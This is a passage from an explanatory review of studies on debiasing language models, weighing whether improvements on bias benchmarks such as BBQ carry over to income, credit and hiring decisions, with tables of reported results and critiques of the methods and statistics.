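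The 5,000 queries have no answer labels, though any groups appear in the text. Agreement between revisions is a weak replacement for the missing answers, because a model can reach the same wrong conclusion three times.

From the second stage on, the training also includes a term that Feng and colleagues call a fairness regulariser. Let r be the margin by which tuning has shifted the model towards the fair continuation of one example. For a batch of B examples, the term rewards a high value of

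(Σ r)² / (B × Σ r²)

Four examples with margins of 2, 2, 2 and 2 score 1, while margins of 8, 0, 0 and 0 score 0.25. This scoring stops the model from improving only on easy examples. Fairness here is between training examples, not between groups of people.

Feng and colleagues then tested the model on BBQ and on tasks it had not been tuned for. These are its scores out of 100 when it answers directly:

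| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 95.2 | 97.0 |
| UnQover (questions with too little information) | 97.3 | 99.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotyped sentences) | 68.8 | 71.2 |
| Income, from the Adult data | 63.1 | 67.1 |
| Credit | 52.2 | 65.8 |
| Toxic comments | 72.4 | 72.1 |
| School science | 83.7 | 93.1 |
| School mathematics | 87.2 | 87.6 |

The model's score on the credit task rose by nearly 14 points. This could mean that debiasing carried over to credit decisions, or simply that the model became better at the task. Feng and colleagues report one score per task and no gaps between groups, so their results can't distinguish the two. The model's science score also rose, by 9 points, and that gain isn't a reduction in bias.

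In one of the paper's examples, the model first predicts a low income for a married 50-year-old repairman. It then corrects itself, partly on the grounds that married men in this dataset often earn more than $50,000. The corrected answer is accurate, and the paper counts it as a success, but it relies on the man's sex.

Feng and colleagues also report that the method works on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. After tuning, however, 31 of its 32 scores for direct answers match Qwen's to the decimal. Two different models are unlikely to produce that, so the table probably contains a mistake.

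### From stereotypes to jobs, incomes and credit

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, measured gaps between groups using three small open models: Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion). They first corrected each model on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Before this correction, the models assigned 71% to 81% of the probability to the stereotyped answer.

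The FACU method changes all the model's weights to minimise a sum of four terms. The first lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer, the second raises the probability of the opposite answer, and the third penalises the squared difference between these probabilities. The fourth keeps the model close to its original behaviour on neutral questions. The third term was essential because, without it, Gemma and Phi chose the opposite answer more than 99% of the time.

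They then converted records from three datasets into sentences and trained each model to predict the outcome from them: employment in Utah (22,835 people, from the census survey used to move income models between states), income in Adult, and German credit. The first two rows below show the difference in probability between the stereotyped answer and the opposite one. The other rows show the equalized-odds gap between men and women, here the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates.

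| Before → after unlearning | Llama-3.1 | Gemma-2 | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions like those used for tuning | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.418 → 0.029 |
| BBQ questions about gender | 0.360 → 0.225 | 0.621 → 0.328 | 0.519 → 0.469 |
| Employment | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.318 → 0.288 |
| Income | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.399 → 0.362 |
| German credit | 0.130 → 0.240 | 0.221 → 0.167 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

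The correction removed 85% to 93% of the gap on questions like those it was tuned on, 10% to 47% on BBQ, and only 4% to 11% on the employment and income datasets, where accuracy hardly changed. The models still predicted a high income for men about 30 percentage points more often than for women, probably because training on the income records teaches the model that men in the data earn more, whatever it associated with men and women before.

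Arzaghi and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement in equalized odds. The equalized-odds gap shrank in eight of nine comparisons, but their test counts only how often it shrank, so a fall of 0.01 counts as much as a fall of 0.1. The gap in accuracy between men and women shrank in seven of nine, which was not significant.

They also combined unlearning with a correction that uses the task's own records, by adding a copy of each training record with the person's sex swapped. For employment, they tried this with the language model frozen and a simple classifier fitted on top:

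| Equalized-odds gap, employment | Llama-3.1 | Gemma-2 | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.268 | 0.264 | 0.287 |
| Unlearning only | 0.258 | 0.248 | 0.261 |
| Swapped copies only | 0.262 | 0.257 | 0.281 |
| Both | 0.167 | 0.190 | 0.181 |

Neither correction did much alone, but together they removed 28% to 38% of the gap. The combination did little on the income data, where it slightly widened the gap for Gemma. No experiment tested unlearning the stereotypes after training on the task, when that training could no longer bring them back, so the results can't show whether the order matters.

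### Stereotypes that survive a prompt

Many users never retrain a model and only write instructions for it. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model's stereotypes persist under this kind of use in *Bias after Prompting*. They gave the model sentences like "The mechanic called the nurse because she was running late" and asked whom the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured bias as how much more often the model picks that occupation when the pronoun is "he" than when it is "she".

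They measured bias twice, first from the probabilities the model gives to each answer without instructions, then from its answers to a prompt. Across the occupations, the correlation between the two measures was at least 0.94 in all four models. On BBQ questions, it was at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status, but the lower limits were only 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

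They then tried prompts meant to reduce the bias. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Prompt | Average bias | Correlation with the original bias |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| Request to avoid bias | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Request to reconsider the answer | 29.6% | 0.97 |
| Question first asked with neutral placeholders | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| Statement that most people in each job defy the stereotype | 9.3% | −0.47 |
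| Statement that all of them do | 18.1% | −0.62 |

The placeholder method's apparent success did not extend to the three other models, where the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95. The last two prompts reversed the bias in Llama instead of removing it. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no prompt reliably breaks the link.

Correlation is an odd way to judge a correction, though, because it would still be 1 if a prompt halved the bias for every occupation. When Llama received 100 worked examples that went against the stereotypes, with the most biased occupations appearing most often, its average bias fell from 27.8% to 15.1%, but the correlation was still 0.91. The study also compares one kind of stereotype question with another, so it shows that stereotypes persist under prompting but doesn't test decisions like a lender's.

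### A score that moves with the settings

The benchmark score itself may not be stable. Most language models write one word after another, but a diffusion language model fills in a row of blanks over several steps, often more than one at a time. The user can choose how many blanks it fills at each step and in what order. Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, tested three such models on a version of BBQ under 24 combinations of settings. Every model's bias scores changed by more than 40% between settings, and the ranking of the models from least to most biased also changed.

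Saito and colleagues then debiased the models on 10,000 other questions from the same benchmark. At the usual settings, the average ambiguous score of their main model, LLaDA, fell from 0.171 to 0.030. Its scores on tests of general knowledge and of following instructions did not fall significantly. But the scores still depended on the settings, and the debiased LLaDA could rank first, second or third among the three debiased models. Adding a penalty for unequal probabilities of words such as "man" and "woman" made LLaDA's scores steadier but did not work consistently for the other models.

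### What current models do with job applicants

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications, identical except for a typically Black or typically white name, and asked whether to call the applicant, yes or no. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes to the white names 2.1 percentage points more often. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. The pattern for men and women was similar. GPT-5.4-mini, the newest OpenAI model tested, showed neither a racial nor a gender gap.

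Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' training after 2023 caused the reversal. If so, a general correction can affect hiring decisions and even overshoot, much as unlearning did in Gemma and Phi. But the study compares finished products, so it can't show which part of the training was responsible or whether benchmarks like BBQ played any role.

Results from other hiring tests are mixed. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found a preference for women in five of seven models. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found no significant effect of Indian surnames overall, though changing the name could sharply change an individual résumé's score. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) reports that two earlier audits with overlapping sets of models reached opposite conclusions about whether the models favour women and minorities, and that small differences in test design can change the result.

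The order of the candidates is one such difference. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, 697 scenarios with two equally qualified people. In hiring and housing the model had to pick one, and all six favoured whoever came first. The first person in the main test was always from the privileged group, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to prefer privileged candidates. When they reversed the order and averaged the results for hiring, Sonnet's preference for the first position was 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1, and its preference between groups was 0.11 in favour of the disadvantaged candidate.

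Results on BBQ did little to predict this behaviour. The six models scored between 91% and 95% on the benchmark, and their bias scores on the disambiguated questions were too close to distinguish any two models. Yet in scenarios where the candidates differed by race, the models treated them differently between 17% of the time (GPT-5.5) and 37% of the time (GPT-OSS 120B). Part of that range reflects the preference for the first position.

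### Little transfer, or tests too noisy to show it?

The small gains on decisions could mean that most of a benchmark correction doesn't carry over, or that it does but the decision tests are too small to show it.

Noise is a good explanation for the German credit results, where unlearning nearly doubled Llama's gap and halved Phi's, because the dataset has only 1,000 records. If a test set contained 70 women and 140 men who repaid, and the model recognised about 80% of each, the measured difference between the two rates would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. There are fewer defaulters, so the difference in false positive rates is noisier still. The gaps between men and women also have no clear meaning, because the dataset's coding hides people's sex.

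Noise is a poor explanation for the employment and income results. Those datasets are 23 and 49 times as large, and the equalized-odds gap shrank in all 12 comparisons, across both retrained and frozen models. The comparisons share three models and two datasets, so they are not independent, but noise alone would rarely shrink the gap in all of them. Some of the correction seems to reach decisions, but only a small part. If noise were hiding a large effect, some of the 12 gaps should have fallen by much more than 11%.

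A test can also make a correction look better than it is. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared corrections for language models with older methods for ordinary classifiers on income, reoffending and credit data. On test sets with realistic proportions of each group and outcome, the older methods were fairer and more accurate. Earlier studies had reported good results for the language models on test sets with equal numbers from each group and with each outcome. Balancing the test set in this way improved measured fairness by 36% to 138%.

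The gap between benchmark results and decisions may not be limited to BBQ either. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared standard bias tests with realistic uses of a model and found that even the results for different realistic uses were largely uncorrelated with each other. A bank could therefore learn little about bias in its loan decisions from a test on job applications, let alone from BBQ's questions.

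All the evidence that debiasing carries over to decisions about real people's records comes from one study of sex differences in three small models released in 2024. Feng and colleagues could add to it by using their debiased model's existing predictions on the income data to calculate error rates separately for men and women.
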